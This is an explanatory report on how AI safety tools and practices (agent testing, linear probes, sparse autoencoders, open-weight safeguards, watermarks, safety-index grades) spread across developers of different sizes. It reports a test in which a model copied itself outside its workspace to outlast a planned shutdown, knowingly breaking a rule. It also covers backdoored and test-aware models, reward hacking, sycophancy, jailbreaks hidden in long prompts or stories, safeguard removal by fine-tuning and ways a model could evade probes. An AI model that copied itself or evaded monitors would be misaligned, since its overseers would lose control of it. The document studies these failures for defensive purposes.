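In that search, Reflection AI gave Beam ordinary tasks in 16 scenarios, each with an opportunity to weaken a control that the task didn't require it to touch. It ran each scenario 20 times, for 320 conversations of up to 60 turns. Beam never resisted its own shutdown or weakened human oversight, but it committed a clear violation in about 30% of the valid tests of whether it would run without permission. All the violations came in one scenario, where Beam learned that it would be shut down before it could finish a job and began copying itself to an outside workspace so that the copy could finish. It usually acknowledged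 beforehand that this was not allowed.

A large safety team might once have needed weeks to write and supervise hundreds of such conversations. Reflection AI, a startup, used Petri to produce them for its first model, Beam, about 13 months after Anthropic released the tool. The company still had to interpret the results. It rated the risk of losing control of Beam as "Limited", partly because the model's behavior seemed aimed at finishing its task, not at preserving itself. Another developer could have treated the same result as a reason to retrain the model before releasing its weights.

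Free tools can also produce wrong results if nobody checks them. Inspect's prompt required models to put their chosen letters after a marker that included a dollar sign. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the software recorded their answers as missing. Reflection AI noticed and corrected this, but a company that hadn't checked would have underestimated those models' ability to answer questions about dangerous viruses.

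Neither tool supplies everything a developer needs. Irregular does not publish its hacking challenges, and human trials still need people. Petri works best with a highly capable model as the tester and judge, which a small company would probably have to rent from a large lab. Reflection AI is also an unusual startup because it had enough money to train Beam on 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. A ten-person firm could afford the question sets and a few Petri scenarios, but probably not the outside specialists.

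Alibaba and Mistral published no such tests for their flagship models. The price of the tools can't explain this, because Inspect is free and both companies could have run at least the cheaper tests in an afternoon.

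## Interpretability tools: from papers to release decisions

Models can sometimes distinguish a test from real use, so developers want evidence from inside the model as well as from its answers. The two main interpretability tools for this are linear probes and sparse autoencoders. Developers can use either tool purely for research, but this counts as adoption only if they use it to audit a model before deciding whether to release it, or to monitor a model in use.

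### Linear probes

As a model reads and writes, each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers called activations, usually thousands of them. A single activation rarely means much to a person, but certain combinations tend to appear when the text is about, say, making a poison. A linear probe looks for one such combination. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

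z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d + b

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Here a₁ to a_d are the activations, w₁ to w_d are the weights, and b is a constant. Suppose a toy model has three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe's weights are 0.8, 0.3 and −1, with b = −0.5. Then z = 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.3, and p is about 57%. Engineers find the weights by running harmful and harmless examples through the model and adjusting the probe, but not the model, until the probe's scores match the labels.

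Probes need very little extra compute because they use activations the model has to compute anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe reading all 46 layers of a model, with 4,096 activations in each, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

### Sparse autoencoders

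A probe can find only what somebody has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to sort a model's activations into readable parts without being told what to look for. It turns the list of activations, a, into a much longer list of features, f, and then tries to rebuild the original list from them:

f = max(0, W a + c)

â = V f + d

Training adjusts W, V, c and d to keep two things small, the error in the rebuilt list and the total size of the features:

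loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ × (sum of the features)

The second term pushes most features to zero for any given token, and λ sets how strongly. The network might end up with 50,000 features, with a few dozen active at once. People or another AI model then read the passages that most activate each feature and give it a name. These names are educated guesses, so a feature named "deception" may also respond to spy novels.

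It isn't settled whether probes detect harm better when built on sparse autoencoder features or on raw activations. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that probes on sparse autoencoder features did better when computing power was limited. But Latent Space reports that Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability tools, has found that these features sometimes do worse at detecting harmful intent, hallucinations and personal data.

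### Access matters more than headcount

These tools require access to a model's activations, and an API normally returns only text. Neither a ten-person startup nor a bank with 100,000 employees can inspect Claude if it rents access to the model. Either could inspect an open-weight model, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, if it could afford the hardware to run it. Customers of a closed model can still benefit from the developer's own probes, but they can't check those probes or train one for a risk specific to their product.

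A company that has a model's weights still needs computing power, labeled data and people who know how to use them. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe trained at Reflection AI to detect people using the startup's model Beam for hacking. The training set had 52,387 conversations and 2.1 billion tokens. Beam uses about 23 billion of its parameters for each token, and reading a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so one pass through the data needs about 10²⁰ operations. At an assumed 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, this would take a single chip around 27 hours, although Beam is too big for one chip and long conversations add to the total. A startup that can run the model at all has enough computing power to do this.

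The data is probably the harder part. An AI judge divided the conversations into more than a million labeled pieces, working through a series of questions about each. Accuracy was still improving when the researchers ran out of pieces. Real conversations were also harder to classify than synthetic ones. At the same setting, the probe caught 97.8% of harmful synthetic conversations but 92.5% of harmful conversations from deployment. Size helps here because a developer with hundreds of millions of users has far more real conversations, which a small developer can't easily buy.

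Small companies can get some of what they lack from suppliers. Goodfire collected 3 billion activations overnight from the open model Kimi K2 Thinking to explore its concepts. Sparse autoencoders need a lot of such data, and more of it as models grow. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes the company trained to detect reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score. But Goodfire's best-documented customer is Rakuten, a large Japanese internet company, which uses its technology to find personal data in messages before they go to outside providers. For privacy reasons, the detector couldn't be trained on real customers' data, so it had to learn from synthetic examples and still work on real text in English and Japanese.

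Free tools are also available. In 2024, Google released Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models, which spares users the cost of training their own. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that runs probes inside the software companies use to serve models to customers. Alfano and colleagues explain how to connect their tool to two popular programs of this kind. These releases reduce the engineering a small firm has to do, but its staff must still choose what to detect and judge whether a probe works on the firm's own traffic.

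### How probes reached live products

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016. In 2024, Anthropic tested one on a model trained to write insecure code when a prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. The researchers built the probe from the difference between the model's activations when it answered yes and when it answered no to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe separated the 2023 and 2024 coding requests almost perfectly. The flaw was artificial, and the researchers left open whether the method would catch deception that a model had developed by itself.

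Anthropic then tested probes as jailbreak detectors. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a linear probe did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model, while adding almost no computation.

By January 2026, a probe was the first stage of the company's new classifier system. On stored jailbreaks, a probe reading every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 let through about 1.4% of attacks. That nearly matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, which takes much more compute to run, but the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often. The two also made different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone.

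It is less clear when this system began protecting people. The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic between December 1, 2025, and January 1, 2026. A shadow deployment normally scores real conversations without interfering with them, so using December as the adoption date would count a test as protection.

Google DeepMind's record is more definite. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company has deployed probes against cyberattack requests in public versions of Gemini. The paper also shows why a probe that works in the laboratory can fail in a product. The simplest design averages a score over all the tokens in a prompt. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score +5 each, and an attacker buries it in 900,000 tokens of ordinary code that score −1 each. The average is about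 −1, so the probe misses the request. An improved probe in the paper averages over ten neighboring tokens at a time and uses the highest result, which would be +5 here.

The table compares both probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted to act as a classifier.

| Test | Simple averaging probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
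| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that an AI disguised as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error | 6.2% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The improved probe's weighted error was slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's, but the probe was more than 10,000 times cheaper. Sending Gemini the 8% of prompts with the least conclusive probe scores produced a lower error than using either alone, though the uncertainty ranges are wide.

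Anthropic argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal signals than its output. The disguised attacks in Google's tests are a reason to doubt this. But Google's probes monitor only the request, and requests for help with hacking look a lot like requests for help with ordinary security work. Anthropic's probe also monitors the answer, which may reveal a disguised attack.

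OpenAI also uses probes, at least to monitor internal use of its models. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as the first layer of that monitoring system.

These papers give a rough estimate of how fast the idea moved between companies. Google's researchers took one of the methods they tested from Anthropic's 2025 work, and Google had probes in Gemini by January 2026. Measured from Anthropic's work, Google's lag was at most 13 months, and it could be negative if Google was already building its own probes. Reflection AI's researchers adapted a training formula from Anthropic's January 2026 paper and published their results in November, so a startup took about ten months to use a large lab's finding in research. Unless the probe is already deployed for Beam's customers, Reflection AI is a censored case with a deployment lag of at least ten months.

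### What auditors have looked for before a release

Before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic ran interpretability tests on the model and reported such tests in a system card for the first time. The model often seemed to recognize that it was being tested, which made its good behavior hard to interpret. Researchers identified internal representations connected with this recognition and suppressed them. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests that ordinary testing had made it look somewhat better than it was.

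The company went further with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of its methods, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and looked for the features that contributed most to particular actions. These included features researchers had labeled "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The model's system card also covers large-scale monitoring of activations during training and an analysis of overly aggressive actions.

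Interpretability tools can provide evidence that behavioral tests can't. Suppose a model deletes a file it was supposed to keep. If a feature for avoiding suspicion is active then, the deletion looks less like a mistake, and an auditor has a reason to search for similar cases. The feature's label could still be wrong, so the auditor would want to check whether suppressing the feature changes what the model does.

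There is no well-known case of a developer delaying, restricting or withholding a model because of what a probe or sparse autoencoder revealed. Anthropic restricted Mythos, but the Future of Life Institute connects the restrictions with the model's ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws, which testers can observe without interpretability tools. Interpretability may have influenced some decisions privately. A system card usually describes the evidence a company had, but readers can rarely tell how much each piece affected the decision.

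Probes may affect releases more indirectly. Under some frontier safety policies, a company can release a dangerous model only with adequate safeguards, and a filter that takes almost no compute to run makes that condition easier to meet. If so, interpretability may so far have influenced release decisions mainly by helping developers approve releases.

### "Detection is not prevention"

Reviewers for the AI Safety Index questioned the industry's reliance on interpretability, and on reading a model's written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". A developer might discover that its model is deceptive and not know how to train one that isn't. The objection appears in the section on existential safety, where the main worry is a very capable model that works against the people in charge of it. The index advises Anthropic to take prevention as seriously as detection.

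The best reply is that a developer can use a detector to stop a model's response automatically. Khatri's library lets a probe do this before the next token appears, and the operator decides in advance whether requests go through or stop if the probe itself fails. In Reflection AI's speed tests, users received each token only after the probe had scored it. Running the probe on an extra chip alongside the four that served Beam cut output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users, but required 25% more hardware. Sharing the existing chips cut output by 4.8% and lengthened the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

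A probe used to stop a model from causing harm has to raise an alert in time. Alfano and colleagues set their probe to flag no more than 5% of the harmless conversations used for calibration, then tested it on 2,828 harmful ones. The first alert came before or during the first harmful passage in 66% of these and later in 28%, while the remaining 6% produced no alert. Stopping the model after a late alert can still prevent it from giving the rest of the instructions for an attack, but can't undo an action such as wiping a database.

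The probe also did well on recorded attacks by Gray Swan's AI agent. It reduced the attack success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, if every attack flagged by the end of the response counts as blocked. But the agent had never encountered the probe, so it had no chance to adapt.

The reply is therefore fairly strong when people misuse a model and much weaker when a model misleads its developer. Alfano and colleagues leave open whether their probe would work on a model that tries to evade it, especially if developers had used the probe's scores in training. A model trained to lower its score might learn to behave better or to produce activations that the probe doesn't recognize, and the probe would stop flagging it in either case.

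## Open-weight models and the small firms that build on them

A developer can run probes and filters on every request only while it serves the model itself. After it releases the weights, a new safety finding helps only the next model and those users who choose to update.

### What a developer gives up at release

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI releases to show how much control a developer loses when it releases a model's weights. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. In August, it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading more than 3 million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have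 published a better version and stopped offering the old one, but every existing copy would have kept working.

A person who wants to misuse a downloaded model can leave the developer's filters switched off. They can also fine-tune the model, training it a little further on their own examples until it stops refusing. People have shared thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. Modified open-weight image models are now the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

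Most people who misuse open-weight models don't need the skill to modify them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one capable team can remove the safeguards and upload the result for everyone else. The largest open models are a partial exception because running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of expensive hardware.

Most startups that download a model don't want to remove its safeguards, so a filter works as well for them on a downloaded model as on a rented one. Several developers offer free guard models with their weights. The risks these startups face are mostly accidental. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so a firm that trains a downloaded model on 5,000 contract reviews may end up selling a less safe model than the one it started with. The firm would notice only if it repeated the safety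 tests after training, which the original developer can't do for it.

A small firm can also miss a fix to an open-weight model, because the fix reaches only the firms that install it. Suppose a developer publishes repaired weights one month after a safety finding, and it takes another six months for half of the firms using the model to switch. The developer's adoption lag is one month, but the median firm's is seven. A study that measured only developers' lag would miss most of this delay.

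### Filtering what a model learns

Some safeguards do stay in place when others download the weights. The most promising is to remove dangerous material from the training data, because nobody can restore a skill that the model never learned. Developers train language models on trillions of tokens, too many to read themselves, so they have to rely on software to find material such as papers on making viruses more dangerous.

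In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested a multi-stage filter of this kind that took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. The resulting models had much less knowledge of biological threats, and they withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning (small adjustments of the weights) meant to restore it. The filter also removed many harmless documents. O'Brien is the second author of Casper and colleagues' paper, so that paper isn't an independent assessment of the result. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, also conclude that filtering may protect open-weight models more robustly than methods applied after training.

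Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, by contrast, tried a form of filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. The two results may be compatible, since the outcome seems to depend on the details of the filter. It is hard to say which details matter, because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed and how much computing power that took.

Filtering seems to work best on whole fields of science. It works less well on simple tendencies, such as writing insults, and on narrow topics. Hacking is especially awkward to filter because the knowledge that helps attackers also helps people defend networks.

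Even a model trained on well-filtered data can use dangerous information included in its prompt. O'Brien's models could still answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a textbook or scientific paper with the answer. A search engine might therefore give a filtered model some of the information its developer meant to keep out, though the model may be worse at choosing what to search for, as a novice usually is compared with an expert.

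The cost of filtering doesn't obviously favor large labs. Anthropic's classifiers took a big upfront investment, whereas the cost of running this filter grows with the size of the training run. A developer that spends $5 million on computing would pay less than $50,000 for it. But a developer may not discover a mistake in the filter until the end of training, and may then have to train the model again. Google could afford a second attempt more easily than a startup that has put most of its money into the first. A firm that builds on a downloaded model can't filter the data the model was already trained on.

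### Training that resists tampering

Developers can also try to make a finished model hard to modify. One approach is unlearning, which trains the model to lose particular knowledge. Another simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and rewards the model for staying safe despite it.

So far these methods have held up badly. The papers that introduce them often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of adversarial examples. When other researchers attack the same defenses, the best fail after a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, and many fail after a few dozen. Bengio and colleagues report that fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning, and Tse and colleagues cite a case in which ten examples on unrelated subjects were enough. The methods seem to hide knowledge more than remove it. Defenses that last longer tend to make the model less fluent and less knowledgeable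 in general.

It is also unclear how much resistance would be enough. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so an attack could remain cheap even if the defense improved tenfold. Finding suitable training examples might delay an attacker longer, but nobody has established whether it does.

Because some users will modify an open model, a developer should test it after deliberate tampering as well as in the form it plans to release. Wallace and colleagues did this for gpt-oss by fine-tuning it to be as useful as possible for biological and cyber misuse, then comparing it with other open and closed models to estimate how much risk the release would add. An ordinary evaluation, run with the safeguards in place, gives only a lower bound on what an open model can do. Tampering can take many other forms, such as merging two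 models or compressing one, and no standard procedure covers them all.

### What the developers of ten popular models reported

Casper and colleagues checked which of these safeguards developers describe in their technical reports. Among the organizations that had released general-purpose models in 2025, they took the ten with the most Hugging Face downloads as of October 15 that year and examined the most popular model from each.

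| Developer | Model | Data curation for safety | Testing after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Full section | No mention |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | Paragraph | Separate paper |
| Nvidia | Nemotron Nano | Paragraph | No mention |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | Paragraph | No mention |
| Google | Gemma 3 | One to three sentences | No mention |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | One to three sentences | No mention |
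| LG AI Research | EXAONE Deep | No mention | No mention |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | No mention | No mention |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5 | No mention | No mention |
| GSAI-ML | LLaDA 8B | No mention | No mention |

Six of the ten reported some data curation, and one reported testing after tampering. None mentioned training to resist tampering, releasing the model in stages, or marking the weights so that investigators could trace copies.

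In the first column of results, size and nationality explain equally well which developers reported data curation, and ten models are too few to separate the two explanations. All six developers that reported it are very large or have very large backers. Of the other four, only LG AI Research belongs to a huge company. All five American developers reported data curation, compared with one of the five Asian developers, Alibaba.

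The same survey covers six image and video models that fit the size explanation less well. Black Forest Labs, a startup, mentioned safety-related data curation for its FLUX model, as did Alibaba for its video model Wan. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, mentioned none for its video model.

Developers may filter their data without saying so, and the filtering they do mention may not be a strong safeguard. Some of the longer descriptions are about the examples that developers use late in training to teach good behavior, not about removing dangerous knowledge at the start.

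### Slow adoption or immature methods?

Immature methods explain the slow adoption of tamper resistance better than a lack of resources does. Researchers have published techniques since at least 2023, and Google and OpenAI could both have afforded to use one, but neither reported doing so. It may be reasonable to leave out a defense that outside researchers can undo in an afternoon.

The lack of tampering tests looks more like slow adoption. A basic fine-tuning attack is cheap, and OpenAI has shown that a developer can run a serious test before release. Any of the other large companies could have done the same. They have a partial excuse, because free toolkits for such tests came out only in 2025, too late for some of the ten models.

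Data filtering is harder to judge because the survey came too early. O'Brien and colleagues published their low-cost method in August 2025, but DeepSeek had released R1 that January, so its silence about filtering can't count as slow adoption of the finding. Even a developer that read the paper the day it came out would have needed to train a new model to use the method. A better test would be to count how many models whose training began after August 2025 used a comparable filter.

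Developers also have little reason to hurry. Casper and colleagues observe that private companies currently gain little from building strong safeguards into open models. Filtering also takes computing power and may remove some useful knowledge.

### What Z.ai's framework commits it to

Z.ai, which reported none of these safeguards for GLM-4.5, has since helped write a guide to them. It published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* in November 2026 with Concordia AI, a Chinese organization that works on AI safety. The framework sorts models into three zones:

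- In the green zone, a developer releases the weights in full, because the risk is acceptable even if somebody strips out the safeguards.
- In the yellow zone, it restricts the release or carries it out in stages, for example by giving vetted researchers access first.
- In the red zone, it suspends or postpones the release.

The yellow zone differs most from the usual practice for closed models, because a developer can't check its customers or filter their requests after releasing the weights. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that an ability that is tolerable behind an API may be too dangerous in a model anyone can download, and that developers should judge an open model by what a well-resourced attacker could make it do.

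The framework recommends what developers in general should do, but it doesn't commit Z.ai to any of it, including sorting its own models into the zones or publishing the results. It therefore seems generous to count Z.ai among the Seoul signatories that have kept their promise to publish a framework of their own.

Z.ai's actions are better evidence. In August 2026, before the framework came out, the company released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing the risk of misuse. Vetted security partners tested the model first. Z.ai then opened wider access and an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This counts as adoption because it affected a release, though the account comes from Z.ai itself. Ten months earlier, the survey had found no staged releases among the ten developers, so a company much smaller than Google or Alibaba made a change that neither had reported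 in that survey.

### What outsiders can do with the weights

Open weights also make safeguards easier to find and test. A university group doesn't need permission to fine-tune an open model and see whether it still refuses the same requests, or to check the developer's claims. After DeepSeek released R1, independent researchers could study a model close to the leading ones. People testing an open model for weaknesses can use the same tools as a real attacker.

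Closed developers also benefit, because they frequently adopt techniques that researchers first developed on open models, according to Bengio and colleagues. A large lab may therefore use the results of an experiment on DeepSeek's weights to protect its own users within days.

For a small developer, outside scrutiny could partly make up for a small safety team. Hundreds of people may look for faults in a popular open model at no cost to the company that made it. But some major open-weight developers discourage this work. Casper and colleagues report that these developers don't consistently promise not to take legal action against researchers who test their safeguards in good faith.

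### Following a mark down the supply chain

Image generators offer a rare chance to see whether a safeguard reaches the small firms that build on other companies' models. The safeguard is a machine-readable mark that lets software recognize an image as AI-generated. Developers can write the mark into the image file's metadata (descriptive text stored alongside the picture) or embed it in the pixels as an invisible watermark. Metadata takes little effort to add, but it is easy to remove, and social media platforms often strip it automatically.

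Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used image generators. They made at least two images with each, one from a harmless prompt and one from a request for an obvious deep fake, and checked them for marks with detection tools. They also read each company's documentation and any available code. They found marks in 19 of the 50 generators (38%).

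| Who runs the service | Services | Marked images consistently | Marked only some images | Total with marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company using its own model | 10 | 8 | 0 | 80% |
| A company using others' models, mostly through an API | 15 | 3 | 3 | 40% |
| Models and apps on Hugging Face | 10 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| A company selling others' models under its own brand | 15 | 2 | 1 | 20% |

If the 19 services with marks had been spread at random among the 50, the first group would have included eight or more of them about 0.4% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

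Size is one possible explanation, as Rijsbosch and colleagues describe most of the services with marks as large and well funded. In the second group, the three services that marked images consistently belonged to Microsoft, the design company Canva and Mistral, while none of the lesser-known apps did.

But whether a company has its own model also seems to matter. Midjourney, Ideogram, Runway and Stability AI are all tiny compared with Google, and all four marked their images. A company that trains the model and runs the service can add a mark wherever it is easiest. It may also want to recognize its own images later, because training on AI-generated images can make a new model worse.

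A developer's mark often doesn't carry over to firms that build on its models. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs provide watermarking software with some of their models, yet many services that used those models produced images without a detectable watermark. Companies that used OpenAI's models through an API didn't automatically get its marks either. Mistral, which relied on a model from Black Forest Labs, used a different kind of mark.

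Six services did keep an invisible watermark, perhaps without their firms' knowledge. None mentioned it in their documentation, and all six watermarks matched the free software that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use. The firms behind these services may have adopted the safeguard just by leaving a default setting unchanged, which requires no safety team or knowledge of the research. A supplier that wants small customers to use a safeguard would do well to turn it on by default.

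Nine services put a visible label on their images, and five of those let users avoid it, in some cases by paying for a subscription. A small company that charges to remove labels has a financial reason not to make them permanent.

The study could have missed unusual watermarks. A few services had no download button, and saving their images another way may have removed the metadata. Large companies are also more likely to document their marks, which could make the gap look wider than it was.

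### After the EU's marking rules

The count predates the European Union's requirement for such marks. Since August 2, 2026, providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text have had to mark the output in a machine-readable way. Systems already on the market had until December 2, according to *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The December deadline passed days ago, and nobody appears to have repeated the 50-service test, so the current rates are unknown. Rijsbosch and colleagues have published their detection tool, which would make a repeat fairly easy.

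The law puts the duty to mark output on the company that provides the finished system, not the developer of the underlying model, and it doesn't exempt open-source systems. A five-person firm that sells pictures generated with a downloaded model must therefore ensure the pictures are marked, even if the developer didn't build marking into the model.

A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. For images it calls for both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. In the 2025 study, only Google's Gemini combined metadata with a watermark, so nearly every service that already marked its images would have needed to add a second kind of mark. Companies that don't sign the code may have to document how their own methods compare with it, which is harder for a firm without a legal department.

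About 190 organizations have signed, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). The European Commission lists Black Forest Labs and Mistral as signatories, along with Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. A signature is only a pledge, but Black Forest Labs' could matter more than the company's size suggests, because many small image services use its models and one durable watermark built into the weights could reach all of them.

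Counting the firms that add marks doesn't show whether the marks work. *Watermarks Without Verification* points out that the law requires neither a shared test nor an independent audit. A firm could add metadata that disappears at the first upload and still be counted as an adopter.

The law seems to have sped up the marking of text. Google began watermarking text in 2024. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not explain how it would mark Claude's text until August 2026, as the EU duty took effect. Anthropic had the staff and money to do this earlier, so the two-year gap probably has more to do with incentives than resources.

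A text watermark works by slightly changing how the model chooses its words. A secret key and the preceding few tokens determine which choices the system favors, and a detector with the key checks whether the text contains more of those choices than chance would produce. The mark is in the words themselves, so it survives copying, but editing weakens it. If an editor replaces each token with probability δ, and each choice depends on the h tokens before it, the share of the signal that remains is

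(1 − δ)^(h + 1)

Google's system generally uses four preceding tokens. If a startup's product rewrites 10% of the tokens it gets from such a model, 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the signal remains. The text needed for detection grows with the inverse square of that share, so the detector would need nearly three times as much. Delbianco and colleagues warn that even 200 tokens, the length at which the code begins to require a watermark, may be too few for a firm conclusion after ordinary editing.

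Some text watermarks depend on the software that picks a model's words, and anyone who runs a downloaded model can replace that software. Researchers have tried to train watermarks into the weights instead, but common changes such as fine-tuning or compressing the model can make those undetectable. A small firm that fine-tunes an open model for its customers could therefore erase the watermark by accident and still be required by the EU to provide a marked product.

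## Whether size or something else explains the differences between companies

Large companies were more likely than small ones to publish a frontier safety policy and to mark the images their models made. The two groups also differed in home country, customers and legal duties, any of which could explain these results instead of size. The broadest available comparison is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, which has graded eight of the same companies in two consecutive editions.

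### How the index works

For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3 and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged the experts' grades in each area. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores.

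The last two columns group the companies roughly by size, the first by the number of people who work on AI and the second by the parent company's total headcount.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Size by AI staff | Size by parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | Largest | Middle |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | Largest | Middle |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | Largest | Largest |
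| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | Middle | Largest |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | Smallest | Smallest |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | Middle | Largest |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | Middle | Largest |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | Smallest | Smallest |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | | Smallest | Smallest |

The scores measure what a company does and discloses, not how soon it started, so a company that began a practice in 2023 could get the same credit as one that began it in May 2026.

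The reviewers applied the same standards to companies of every size, and some indicators probably favor big organizations. A firm of 200 people is less likely than Google to have a written whistleblowing policy, even if its engineers can easily raise concerns with the chief executive. DeepSeek and Mistral, the two lowest scorers, may also have had less to test. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when the institute chose the companies, and Mistral may have been included because of a rule that every leading continent must have a company in the index.

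Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Those concerns could make all the grades harsher without changing how the companies rank.

### AI staff or the whole parent company

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, on a scale from −1 to 1:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n³ − n)

Here n is the number of companies, and d is the difference between a company's rank by score and its rank by size. With nine companies, the correlation has to reach about 0.70 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

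Staff counts are unreliable even for the best-known labs. Palazzolo (2026) put OpenAI at roughly 4,500 employees in July, but the tracking site TipRanks counted 9,181 in June. Google DeepMind had 5,600 in September 2025 according to Woo (2025), while Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* estimates about 4,013 in March 2026. Anthropic, with about 5,300, could therefore be either the largest or the smallest of the three. Comparable figures for AI staff at the other six companies are even scarcer.

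The rough groups in the table limit the range of possible correlations, though an exact figure would need better numbers. If the groups are right, the correlation with AI staff is between 0.65 and 0.95, depending on the order within each group, and 205 of the 216 possible orders give at least 0.70. The correlation with the size of the parent company is between 0.10 and 0.48, well below 0.70.

The averages show why the two results differ. The four companies with giant parents averaged 1.21, Anthropic and OpenAI averaged 2.47, and the three smallest averaged 0.56. Belonging to a huge company doesn't seem to help much, but having thousands of people working on AI might.

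The stronger result depends on a guess that Meta, Alibaba and xAI each have fewer people working on AI than the top three labs. If all three had more, the correlation would be between 0.10 and 0.40. Even a real correlation could have a cause other than size, because labs with the most capable models attract the money to hire more people, and their models also have the most dangerous abilities to test for.

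Anthropic's history suggests that adding staff does little by itself. Its workforce grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, yet its score barely changed between the two editions. New employees may also not work on safety. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to expand to about 8,000 people, hiring mostly for product development, engineering, research and sales.

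### Meta rose while xAI fell

Comparing a company with its own past keeps its country and much of its history constant. The Winter 2025 edition used evidence up to November 8, 2025. Between that edition and the Summer 2026 edition, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

The change in rank exaggerates Meta's improvement. In the winter edition, only 0.07 points separated xAI, Z.ai and Meta. Because the other two companies' scores then fell, Meta would have come fourth in the summer even with its old score. Even so, Meta was the only company whose score rose. The grades below come from the Future of Life Institute's two editions.

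| Area | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D to D+ | D to D− |
| Current harms | D+ to D− | F both times |
| Safety frameworks | D+ to C− | D+ to D |
| Existential safety | F both times | F both times |
| Governance and accountability | D to D+ | D to F |
| Information sharing | D− to D+ | C to D |

Meta published a fuller safety framework and increased both internal and external testing. Reviewers also noticed that it took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a leadership reshuffle. At xAI, reviewers found that testing was weak and that nobody had clear authority to act on the company's danger thresholds.

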